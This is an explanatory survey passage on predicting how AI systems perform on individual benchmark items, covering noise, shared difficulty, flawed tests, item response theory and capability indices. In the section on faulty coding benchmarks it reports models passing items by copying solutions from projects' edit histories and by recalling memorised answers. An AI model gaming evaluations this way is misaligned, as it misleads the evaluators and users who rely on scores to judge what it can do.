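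Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran 12 models 30 times each on six tasks, including arithmetic puzzles, programming and sonnet writing, and estimated how much each possible source contributed to the variation in item-level results. The sources they could identify accounted for 73.3% of the variation. These were mainly the difficulty of the items and how well each system suited particular benchmarks and items, while differences that affected a whole run contributed only 0.6%. The remaining 26.7% had no observed cause. Since the analysis already allowed for each pairing of system and item, much of this remainder is probably due to chance on individual attempts.

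A separate test of methods for prompting GPT-4.1 Nano used a temperature of 0, which makes a model always choose its most probable token. The results still varied between runs about as much as before, so this setting does not make a system predictable.

Randomness limits how good a forecast can be. If an assessor forecasts f for an item with true success rate p, its expected Brier score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

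The second term is zero if the forecast equals the true rate. The first term does not depend on the forecast at all. When p is 0.7, no forecast made before a single attempt can therefore have an expected Brier score below 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. (A reactive assessor can do better, because the luck has already played out.)

The lowest possible expected score for a whole benchmark is the average of p(1 − p) over its items, which equals μ(1 − μ) − σ² if the true rates have mean μ and variance σ². *Beyond the Singular* (2025) uses the same expression to calculate how much repeated attempts improve the precision of a benchmark score. Here are three imaginary systems that each solve 70% of a benchmark on average.

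| True success rates | Brier score of forecasting 0.7 throughout | Best possible Brier score | Best possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on every item | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on half the items, 0.5 on the rest | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 1 on 70% of the items, 0 on the rest | 0.21 | 0 | 1 |

An assessor that knew every true rate would still have an AUROC of only 0.74 for the system in the middle row. The best assessors in PredictaBoard reached about 0.7 on new items. That score could be mediocre or close to the best possible, depending on how much the systems' results vary between attempts.

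Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when pairs of models were compared on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from randomness in the answers was typically more than twice the standard error from the choice of problems. Averaging repeated attempts at each problem therefore makes such comparisons much more precise, but it does not help someone who has to rely on one answer.

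### Difficulty that systems share

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on 529 items that asked for rough estimates of quantities. Different models tended to be wrong on the same items and in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.59 between two models' errors on the same item. At that correlation, averaging 30 answers from different models helps about as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones.

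Errors in the answer key could produce the same pattern. An audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible errors, but removing them changed the average error per item by only 5.3%. The paper does not establish how much of the rest comes from similar training text and how much from the items themselves.

Researchers disagree about how much shared failure needs a special explanation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for pairs of accurate models and for pairs from the same developer, and the paper interprets this as a sign that models are converging in their mistakes. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) in effect replies that the amount of "excess" agreement depends on how much agreement one expected. Once its statistical model allowed some questions to be harder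 than others, much of the excess disappeared, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative.

Some items are hard for many models, and an assessor can use this pattern without knowing its cause. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the results of thousands of models to sort the items in each of six datasets into ten groups, from easiest to hardest for those models. Models from the Qwen3 family, whose results were not used in the sorting, were consistently less accurate on the harder groups. An item's record with old systems therefore helps predict how new ones will do on it, but the method only works for items that have a record.

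### Strengths of one system

If the same items were hard for all systems, one number for each system and one for each item would be enough to predict the results. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) tested this by hiding 5% of the cells in a large response matrix for MMLU, then comparing two models. The first gives each system one overall ability, and the second gives it separate abilities for STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and for everything else.

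Two abilities predicted the hidden cells better than one, and the difference was far too large to be chance. The total gain was 243.6 nats (a unit of log-probability) over about 704,000 cells, or about 0.00035 nats per cell. On average, the second ability raised the probability given to the correct outcome by about 0.035% of its value. The gain shows that systems have different strengths, but the second ability would hardly change a forecast for any single item.

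The differences can be much larger between benchmarks that test less similar things. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models on four safety benchmarks, with four versions of the scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and manages its work. It attributed 58.8% of the variance to particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks, separate from any general difference between models. Five models are too few for a precise figure, but a model's score on one of these benchmarks was a poor guide to its rank on another.

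### Difficulty for people and difficulty for machines

People often decide whether to trust a system's answer by how hard they would find the item themselves. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues examined this habit in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), comparing several families of models on tasks such as addition and anagrams. The models did worse on items that people considered harder, but even the larger and more extensively trained ones failed some easy items, so users could not safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty.

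Newer models also depart from human difficulty by solving items that people get wrong. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on 200 Dutch word puzzles, each with three human judgments. Aya Expanse 32B, one of the weaker models, solved 18% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong and 47% of those that all three got right. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, solved 72.5% of the same 43 puzzles. The researchers inspected these puzzles and found no single cause. Human difficulty still helped somewhat to predict how the models performed in general, but a person who failed a puzzle and predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would fail it too would usually have been wrong.

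How closely difficulty for models matches difficulty for people depends on how researchers measure difficulty for people. Kordi and colleagues compared difficulty estimated from models' answers with school grades, expert ratings, and proxies such as question length and the number of reasoning steps. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the items the same way and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Most of the correlations were weak. The highest were 0.56, for answer length on a set of competition mathematics problems, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Neither measure was consistent across datasets. The correlation for the number of steps was −0.08 on the competition problems, and the correlation for answer length was −0.28 on MMLU-Pro.

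This is strong evidence against using such labels as a general scale of machine difficulty. It is weaker evidence about what people find hard, because a school grade or a word count doesn't record how people did on the item. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used difficulty scores calculated from students' results on about 4,000 competition mathematics problems. It compared these scores with estimates of how difficult the problems were for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, based on the model's internal activity before it answered. The correlation was about 0.65 at low effort and about 0.45 at high effort.

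The researchers conclude that item difficulty for humans and for models becomes less correlated as models reason for longer. They may be right, but their estimates of model difficulty also became less accurate at high reasoning effort, which would lower the measured correlation even if the true one had not changed. Comparing the students' results with the model's observed success rates would avoid this problem.

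### How many easy steps make a hard item

Some items are hard only because they are long. Suppose a system gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. It then gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes ten steps about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37% of the time.

The same assumptions give the length at which success falls to any chosen rate s. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives this length, which is

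H = ln s / ln p.

For a 50% chance of success, H is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point on single steps makes the system able to handle items ten times as long. (This is one reason to expect the length of a task to predict failure, whether researchers count steps or the hours a person would need.)

Researchers can add steps to a puzzle without changing its rules. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain point. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a later re-examination, notes that the models, surprisingly, wrote much less when the puzzles became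 too large.

A system's success rate can collapse on longer problems even if it follows the rules just as reliably at each step. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi has 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. A system that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve seven disks (127 moves) 88% of the time, ten disks (1,023 moves) 36% of the time and twelve disks (4,095 moves) 2% of the time. On a graph of success rate against number of disks, this would look like a sudden breakdown.

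*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that a complete list of moves for a large tower can be longer than a model's maximum output, so a model that knows the method could still fail. It also objects to the scoring of River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues included these unsolvable puzzles and counted every response to them as a failure, even any that correctly called the puzzle impossible.

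Shojaee and colleagues reply that most models already failed River Crossing at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. They also found that models collapsed earlier on Checker Jumping than on the Tower of Hanoi, though it requires fewer moves. The objections invalidate the results for the largest puzzles but don't explain failure on an 11-move puzzle. A small constant error rate doesn't explain it either, since a model with 99% accuracy per move would have a 90% chance of solving that puzzle.

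The formula pⁿ can give an estimate that is too low or too high because its assumptions of constant accuracy and no error correction often fail. If a system notices and repairs half its errors, its error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. If its accuracy instead drops from 99% to 97% after the first 50 steps, that chance falls from 37% to 13%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that the accuracy of real models changes over a long task and that they sometimes correct their mistakes.

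Errors can also cluster. Suppose half of a system's attempts start from a sound plan and never go wrong, while the other half have 98% accuracy per step. The average accuracy on the first step is 99%, but 57% of attempts reach step 100. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that carry out long tasks, describes a similar split between attempts that go fine and attempts that go badly off course. It calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law" and adds that nobody can yet reliably predict what sends an attempt off course. A forecast based only on the average accuracy per step can therefore be far off, even about the average result.

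### Wording and format

Researchers measure the effect of wording by changing an item's text without changing its meaning. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) paraphrased items from six multiple-choice benchmarks or added typos, extra spaces, quotation marks or irrelevant context. Reviewers judged that 99.8% of the changed items they checked still had all the crucial information.

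For each model, the researchers made a matrix of items by versions and split its variance into a part due to item difficulty and a part due to wording. An item adds only to the difficulty part if the model passes every version or fails every version, and it adds the most to the wording part if the model passes half of them. Wording accounted for about half the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

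The most damaging changes to words and spacing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 percentage points and GPT-5's by 9.3, while paraphrases lowered Claude's by only 0.4. An assessor that uses only the meaning of a question would therefore miss changes to words and spacing that affect the result.

These figures probably overstate the effect of wording on a system in ordinary use. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so their wording component also includes luck, as they acknowledge. They also asked the models to answer with just a letter and limited GPT-5 to minimal reasoning. But when they let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, three of the most damaging changes still lowered its score by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without the reasoning.

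The order of the answer options can also affect whether a model passes an item, and researchers can isolate this effect by rotating the options. A model biased toward the letter B will choose B whichever answer is there. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options for 24 models and found that a bias of this kind was the largest pattern in their errors after overall skill. Little of the pattern remained without one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which shows that a single unusual model can make a pattern look general when the response matrix is small.

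### New names and numbers

A larger change keeps the solution method but replaces the details. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) summarises the best-known experiment of this kind, GSM-Symbolic, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues turned GSM8K questions into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Models performed significantly worse on the new versions. A person who can solve a problem about Anna's 12 apples can normally solve it for Omar's 15, so the result suggested that models relied partly on having seen similar questions.

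*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the experiment with stricter statistics. For five models, the effect disappeared under every version of the prompt it tried. It also argues that researchers must control for differences between the old and new data. For instance, new numbers that make the arithmetic harder would lower scores even without memorisation. It tested only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so its results weaken the original claim but don't settle the question for current systems.

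*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a talk at a 2025 conference, describes an experiment with analogy problems such as "abc changes to abd, so what does pqrs change to?" When the researchers rearranged the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, people did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and several later GPT models did substantially worse.

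The talk also describes a test in which three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, solved visual puzzles and stated the rules they had used. The models stated the intended rule for only about 70% of their correct answers, compared with about 90% for people. A stated rule may not be the one the model used. But if a model did pass an item by using an unintended rule, that pass is weak evidence about the next item, where the two rules may give different answers.

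### Faulty tests and remembered answers

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of the benchmark's hardest items, the 138 out of 500 that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. Each item requires a system to fix a bug in a real program, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 items, and another team checked any flaw they reported.

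They found serious faults in 59.4% of these items. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the system had no way to work out. In one item, the task is for a program to recognise a certain kind of annotation, but the tests fail any solution without a function named `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the request. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the request, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

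The 59.4% applies only to the audited items, so it represents about 82 items, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of these could be solved, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so much of what looked like the best systems' remaining weakness may have been flaws in the tests. OpenAI audited only items that o3 often failed, so it could not have found easy items whose tests accept wrong answers.

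Some systems passed items that should have been nearly impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one of these, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the request did not specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the program's release notes.

To find out how often models were already familiar with the items, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each item for up to 15 turns. For some items, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the problem description. Gemini 3 Flash did so from an item's identification number alone. This shows that the models had seen some of the items, but not that they would have failed them otherwise. A stricter test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the items in its training data and one without, and compare their results.

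OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers the benchmark's 731 public items. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents and a researcher confirmed that 200 of these were broken (27.4% of the 731), and a separate review by five engineers per item counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the items were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

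The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had already reached 80.3%. If 30% of the items were impossible to pass, no system could have scored above 70%, so systems must have passed many of the broken ones. Some broken items have tests that accept incomplete repairs. The engineers put 9.4% of the benchmark in this category, more than twice the share in the agents' review. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had dropped the benchmark after finding that some models also passed items by copying solutions from the projects' own edit histories.

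Statistical methods can flag suspicious items from the response matrix alone, but someone has to read an item to find out what is wrong with it. These faults affect assessors because assessors learn from recorded results. An assessor trained on SWE-bench Verified could correctly predict that a system will fail the `get_annotation` item, but a user who concluded from this that the system cannot make the repair would be misled.

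## Estimating ability and difficulty from past answers

A 0 in the response matrix can result from a weak system or a hard item. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for human tests, separates the two by comparing each cell with the rest of its row and column. Failing an item that most systems pass lowers the estimate of a system's ability, whereas failures by nearly every system raise the estimate of the item's difficulty. IRT needs only the record of successes and failures, not the text of the items.

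### The formulas

The one-parameter model gives each system an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, on the same scale:

P(success) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and it turns 0 into 50%. A system therefore has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly when its ability θ equals the item's difficulty b. If θ = 1, its chance is 73% on an item with b = 0 and 27% on an item with b = 2.

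The two-parameter model also gives each item a discrimination a, which sets how sharply the chance of success changes with ability:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)).

With a = 2, the same system has an 88% chance on the easier item and a 12% chance on the harder one.

Neither formula allows for guessing. On a question with four options, a system with no relevant ability should still be right about a quarter of the time, so the three-parameter model adds a floor c:

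P(success) = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

With c = 0.25 and a = 1, the chance of a correct answer on the harder item rises from 27% to 45%. A four-parameter version replaces the first 1 in this formula with a ceiling d, for items that even the strongest systems sometimes miss.

### Fitting them to a response matrix

Nobody observes θ or b directly. To fit an IRT model, researchers search for the values that make the recorded results as probable as possible. In the small example matrix, system A solved items 1, 2 and 3, system B solved items 1 and 2, and system C solved only item 1. Suppose, to begin with, that their abilities are 1, 0 and −1. Under the one-parameter model, the best estimate of an item's difficulty is the one at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number. For item 2, which two systems solved, that means

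σ(1 − b) + σ(0 − b) + σ(−1 − b) = 2.

The solution is b ≈ −0.80, where the three chances are 86%, 69% and 45%. For item 3, which only A solved, b ≈ 0.80. Item 1, which all three systems solved, has no finite estimate because the fit keeps improving as b falls. Item 4, which no system solved, has none either, because its fit keeps improving as b rises.

The estimate here depends only on the number of successes. If B and C had solved item 2 and A, the strongest system, had failed it, item 2's difficulty would still be −0.80. The two-parameter model would give different results for the two cases, because an item that strong systems fail and weak ones pass cannot have a high discrimination.

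The next step holds the items fixed and re-estimates the abilities, and the two steps alternate until the values stop changing. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use this scheme for the two-parameter model and warn that it may settle on values that are not the best. It fails immediately on the small matrix because A solved both items that have a finite difficulty, so its estimated ability would rise without limit. This is less likely with larger matrices, and researchers also discard items with identical results for every system or put bounds on the estimates.

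IRT models can be hard to fit to large datasets. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 2,211 language models on six benchmarks. A standard IRT program failed to converge on four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. The paper's method replaces the hard optimisation problem with a series of easier least-squares problems, none of which can make the fit worse. It ran 41 to 86 times faster than the best alternative.

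### An arbitrary zero and unit

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because the formulas use only the difference between them. In the two-parameter model the unit is arbitrary too. If we multiply every θ and b by 10 and divide every a by 10, the product a(θ − b) stays the same. For example, a system with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of success on an item with b = 0 and a = 1. If we rescale this way and then add 100 to every θ and b, the same system has θ = 110, the item has b = 100 and a = 0.1, and the chance is still 73%.

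Researchers have to fix the scale by convention, often by setting the average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. An ability of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average of the systems in the matrix. If someone adds fifty stronger systems and refits, that system may drop below 0 even though its answers haven't changed. Changing the convention doesn't change the order of the systems, though. Qu and colleagues prove that fits that imply the same probabilities rank the systems in the same order, as long as no item has a negative discrimination.

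### Success rates instead of single marks

Because language models sample their answers, repeated attempts give more information than a single mark for each system and item. If a system solves an item on 7 of 10 attempts, the odds of success are 7 to 3, and under the one-parameter model its estimated ability is ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 above the item's difficulty. A single success shows only that the system's ability is probably not far below the item's difficulty.

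Takayama and Shimizu fit such data by letting each cell hold Y successes out of W attempts. The fit then minimises the sum over all cells of

W ln(1 + e^η) − Yη, where η = a(θ − b).

(They also multiply a by a constant, which only changes its unit.) For one cell alone, the minimum is where Wσ(η) = Y, meaning the predicted number of successes equals the observed number. Y does not have to be a whole number. If a language model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the correct option, we can set Y = 0.7 and W = 1.

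This treats the probability of an option as a success rate, which Takayama and Shimizu call a substantive assumption. The probability that a model assigns to the letter B immediately after a question may differ from how often it reaches B after a page of reasoning. When they combined probabilities from one public leaderboard with right-or-wrong marks from another, the estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two.

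Repeated attempts also can't replace a varied set of systems. Thirty systems with ten attempts each produce 300 marks per item but only thirty positions on the ability scale, and an item's difficulty and discrimination are estimated from how success changes between those positions. Human testing programmes can calibrate items on large samples of people, but AI researchers often have only tens or hundreds of distinct models, many of them closely related.

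### Which items separate systems, and which look faulty

An item with a = 2 and b = 0 separates a system with ability 1 from one with ability −1 very well, since their chances are 88% and 12%. With a = 0.2 the chances are 55% and 45%, so the item contributes little to a ranking. Even a highly discriminating item only separates systems near its own difficulty. Two systems with abilities of 3 and 4 would both pass the a = 2 item more than 99% of the time. (Some test designers use this to choose each item according to a system's previous answers.)

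Items that strong systems fail more often than weak ones are worth checking, since the answer key may be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) searched for such items among 20,986 from seven benchmarks. Some items are science or mathematics questions, while others require choosing the best of several responses to a request. The study used 114 models released between 2023 and 2026, excluding near-duplicates so that no two models' results correlated at 0.8 or more.

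The researchers fitted the data in two stages to stop faulty items from distorting the ability estimates. They first estimated abilities from 16,300 items on which models that did well elsewhere also tended to do well. With those abilities fixed, they fitted the four-parameter formula to each of 19,164 items twice, once with the ceiling d set to 1 and once with it set to 0. The curve rises with ability when d = 1 and falls when d = 0. For example, if c = 0.5, a = 2 and b = 0, the falling curve gives a model with ability −1 a 44% chance of matching the answer key and a model with ability 1 a 6% chance. Each item's score is the average log-likelihood per model under the falling curve minus the average under the rising one, so a positive score means that the falling curve fits better.

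One item with a high score, 0.158, is about business etiquette in Japan. The response marked as better claims that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings, while the rejected one covers hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality. The score means that each model's result is, on average, about 17% more probable under the falling curve than under the rising one.

Positive scores went to 874 items. As a check, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 judge each item after reading arguments from models on both sides. It judged 81% of the items with positive scores to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 highest-scoring items, excluding those it considered a matter of taste, it judged 95% to be mislabelled.

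The much simpler method of ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key did nearly as well, with 91.5% precision at the same cutoff. Most of the signal therefore comes from disagreement among strong models, and the curves add a little more. Precision among the top 100 items fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

The check is not fully independent, because GPT-5.4 is a strong model and may share the others' mistakes. Removing it from the 114 hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out a bias that strong models share. Six of the flagged items come from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and validated. Land and Bikel think that weaker models guessed on these items while stronger ones converged on a plausible wrong answer. A wrong answer key would produce the same pattern in the response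 matrix, so they recommend using the scores to decide which items a person should review.

The flagged items can also reveal an unusual model. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores responses by how much people would prefer them, matched the apparently wrong answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the benchmark, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to benchmarks like this one.

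### How well the fit predicts missing results

Land and Bikel also hid a random 10% of the cells, refitted the formula to the rest and forecast the hidden results. They measured the forecasts by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecast gave to the actual result. The IRT forecast scored 0.271. Using each item's success rate as the forecast scored 0.339, and using the overall success rate scored 0.427. These scores mean the forecasts typically gave the actual result probabilities of 76%, 71% and 65%. The expected calibration error was only 0.012.

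This is good evidence that IRT can fill gaps in a response matrix. It is weaker evidence that the curves add much, because neither of the simpler forecasts accounted for which models were strong. The test also did not cover new models or new items, since every hidden cell belonged to a model and an item with other recorded results.

A fit with one ability explains little about why a system fails. It can attribute a failure to the item's difficulty exceeding the system's ability, but difficulty summarises how often systems failed the item, and ability summarises how often the system succeeded. A fit with several abilities could give a more specific reason, such as weak mathematics in a system that reads well.

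### One ability or several

Multidimensional IRT gives each system more than one ability. In a compensatory model, strength in one makes up for weakness in another:

P(success) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b).

In a non-compensatory model, an item requires both, and their chances multiply:

P(success) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

If one system has abilities (1, 1) and another has abilities (3, −1), with all weights equal to 1 and all difficulties equal to 0, the compensatory model gives both systems an 88% chance of answering correctly. The non-compensatory model gives the balanced system a 53% chance and the lopsided one 26%.

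Researchers disagree about how many abilities language models have. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved quantities whose weighted sums reproduce the scores on many tests. For 29 models on 27 tasks, they found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together these explained 82% of the variance, a result that Wang and colleagues cite in support of constructs. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests, tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling, a trade-off that a single ability could not represent.

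The sample was very small for this method, and the fit was poor, with one standard index at 0.70, below the 0.95 that researchers usually want as a minimum. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced nearly the same three groups of tasks.

Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and concluded that they differ in one general ability, which explained 85% of the variance. Adding a second factor raised this only to 87%. In a separate set of 88 models on ten language tests, the general ability also explained 85% of the variance.

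A revised version of the study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used 591 models and 12 tests that included more mathematics. The general factor's share fell to 66%, and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading also appeared. The plan was to confirm four narrower abilities under a general one, but the statistical model for that structure produced impossible values (negative variances).

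Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applied principal component analysis to benchmark scores in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, then the next best sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Epoch AI found one large component, a second that was borderline significant, and others no larger than random data would produce. Systems that score high on the second component, named after Anthropic's Claude models, tend to be good at multi-step work with tools and bad at vision and mathematics.

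### Two planning abilities

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found two separate abilities within planning. They gave 11 models 1,040 planning problems in eight categories. The models either answered directly, reasoned step by step or worked as agents that could keep notes in files. One ability seemed to cover immediate steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change, and the other the wider structure of a problem, such as which situations can ever arise. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly changed the second. If that holds for other systems, using a bigger model would do little to fix failures on structural problems.

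The non-compensatory model with two abilities predicted 86.1% of hidden results correctly, compared with 84.7% for a model with one ability and 86.3% for a model with four. Huang and colleagues chose two partly because a compensatory model with two abilities was hardly better than a model with one. They took this as a sign that strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. But their compensatory formula adds the two abilities with equal weights on every item. This reduces each system's abilities to a single number, so the model is equivalent to the one-ability model and could not have done much better. A fair comparison would let the weights vary from item to item.

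Their other evidence for two abilities is also weaker than it looks. AIC and BIC, standard scores that reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters, both favoured the non-compensatory model with two abilities. The penalty per parameter is 2 in AIC and ln n in BIC, where n is the sample size. The published values imply that n was 9, although the study had 1,040 items and far more than nine combinations of model and method. If n had been 10 or more, BIC would have favoured one ability. The better forecasts of hidden results don't depend on n and are stronger evidence for a second ability.

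### How the sample affects the count

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the number of factors found depends on which systems and tests are included. Suppose each system's mathematics score is its overall quality plus a separate strength in mathematics, and its reading score is the same overall quality plus a separate strength in reading. These two strengths are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1 across systems. The correlation between the tests then depends on how much the systems differ in overall quality.

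| Systems in the sample | Standard deviation of overall quality | Correlation between tests | Variance explained by one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and strong, from many years | 3 | 0.90 | 95% |
| Similar, from the same month | 0.5 | 0.20 | 60% |

Systems have the same kinds of strengths in both rows, but a researcher would probably report one ability from the broad sample and might report two from the narrow one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* acknowledges that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. Ilić's sample was very broad, with models from 1 million to 180 billion parameters.

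The factors an analysis finds also depend on the mix of tests. Suppose ten tests measure two unrelated abilities perfectly. If five tests measure each ability, each ability accounts for half the variance. If nine tests measure the same ability, a single factor accounts for 90%, and the tenth test looks like an oddity. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because their 27 tasks included several that measured it directly. Ilić's leaderboard had no such tasks, and he also removed subtests on which many models did little better than guessing. His remaining tests were multiple-choice questions, mostly on academic and professional subjects.

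The methods also divide the variation differently. Principal component analysis assigns as much of it as possible to the first component. Burnell and colleagues allowed their factors to correlate, and the correlation between comprehension and reasoning was 0.51. Psychologists often explain correlated factors in people by a general ability that contributes to the narrower ones. A study that finds three factors and a study that finds one can therefore both describe systems with a general ability and some particular strengths.

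The *ADELE technical blog* compares the results of Burnell and colleagues, Ilić and Epoch AI, and attributes their disagreement to unmet preconditions of factor analysis. One precondition is a set of tests broad enough to cover the relevant aspects of intelligence. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI systems may need a different one.

For prediction, the choice between estimating one ability and several matters most when a new task relies on a strength that varies among the systems being compared. A single ability estimate may be enough to predict that a 2026 model will beat a 2023 model. It is less useful for comparing two current models of similar overall quality, because their particular strengths may decide which one succeeds.

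### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a current attempt to put many AI systems on one scale. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles the two-parameter model, with a whole benchmark in the place of an item:

expected score of system m on benchmark b = σ(α(C − D)),

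where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Every system can have a value even though no system has taken every benchmark, because systems that took several benchmarks link them together.

Suppose the slopes are all 1 and system M took two benchmarks, scoring 50% on the first and 27% on the second. The second benchmark is then one unit harder. System K took only the first and scored 73%, which puts its ability one unit above that benchmark's difficulty. System L took only the second and scored 50%, which gives it the same ability as K, even though K and L took no benchmark in common.

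The comparison between K and L relies entirely on M. If M were unusually good at the kind of work in the second benchmark and scored 50% there, the two benchmarks would appear equally hard. L's estimated ability would then be one unit below K's, although neither system had changed. With many linking systems, such quirks partly cancel out unless the systems share them. In a comment on Epoch AI's announcement, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index's creators say that they prioritise the most advanced models and that coverage of smaller ones is spottier.

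Adding people to the sample causes a larger problem, because no single order of difficulty fits both people and AI. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* puts human test-takers on the scale and notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, so it also tries a version with four abilities.

By convention, the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that values are meaningful only when compared between models. It adds that the scale is linear, so in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the scale's intervals, like those of IQ, come from the assumptions of the statistical model.

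The algebra supports the objection. If we replace each ability θ with A = e^θ and each difficulty b with B = e^b, the one-parameter formula becomes

σ(θ − b) = A / (A + B).

Every predicted score is the same on both scales. But three systems at 0, 1 and 2 on the old scale are at 1, 2.7 and 7.4 on the new one, so progress that looked steady now seems to accelerate. Benchmark scores can't show which spacing is right. This matters because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes using the scale to detect accelerations in AI progress. A change in the index's trend is still a fact about the scores, but whether "capability" itself has sped up depends on the scale.

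Epoch AI justifies using a single scale by the agreement between benchmarks. It reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories. Epoch AI notes that some of this agreement comes from comparing models of different ages, and describes the work as an early attempt at joining benchmarks together. The index is a reasonable summary of which systems are generally stronger. Its curves can estimate a system's score on a benchmark it has not been tested on, but they contain no information about which items the system will fail.

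### Items that nobody has attempted

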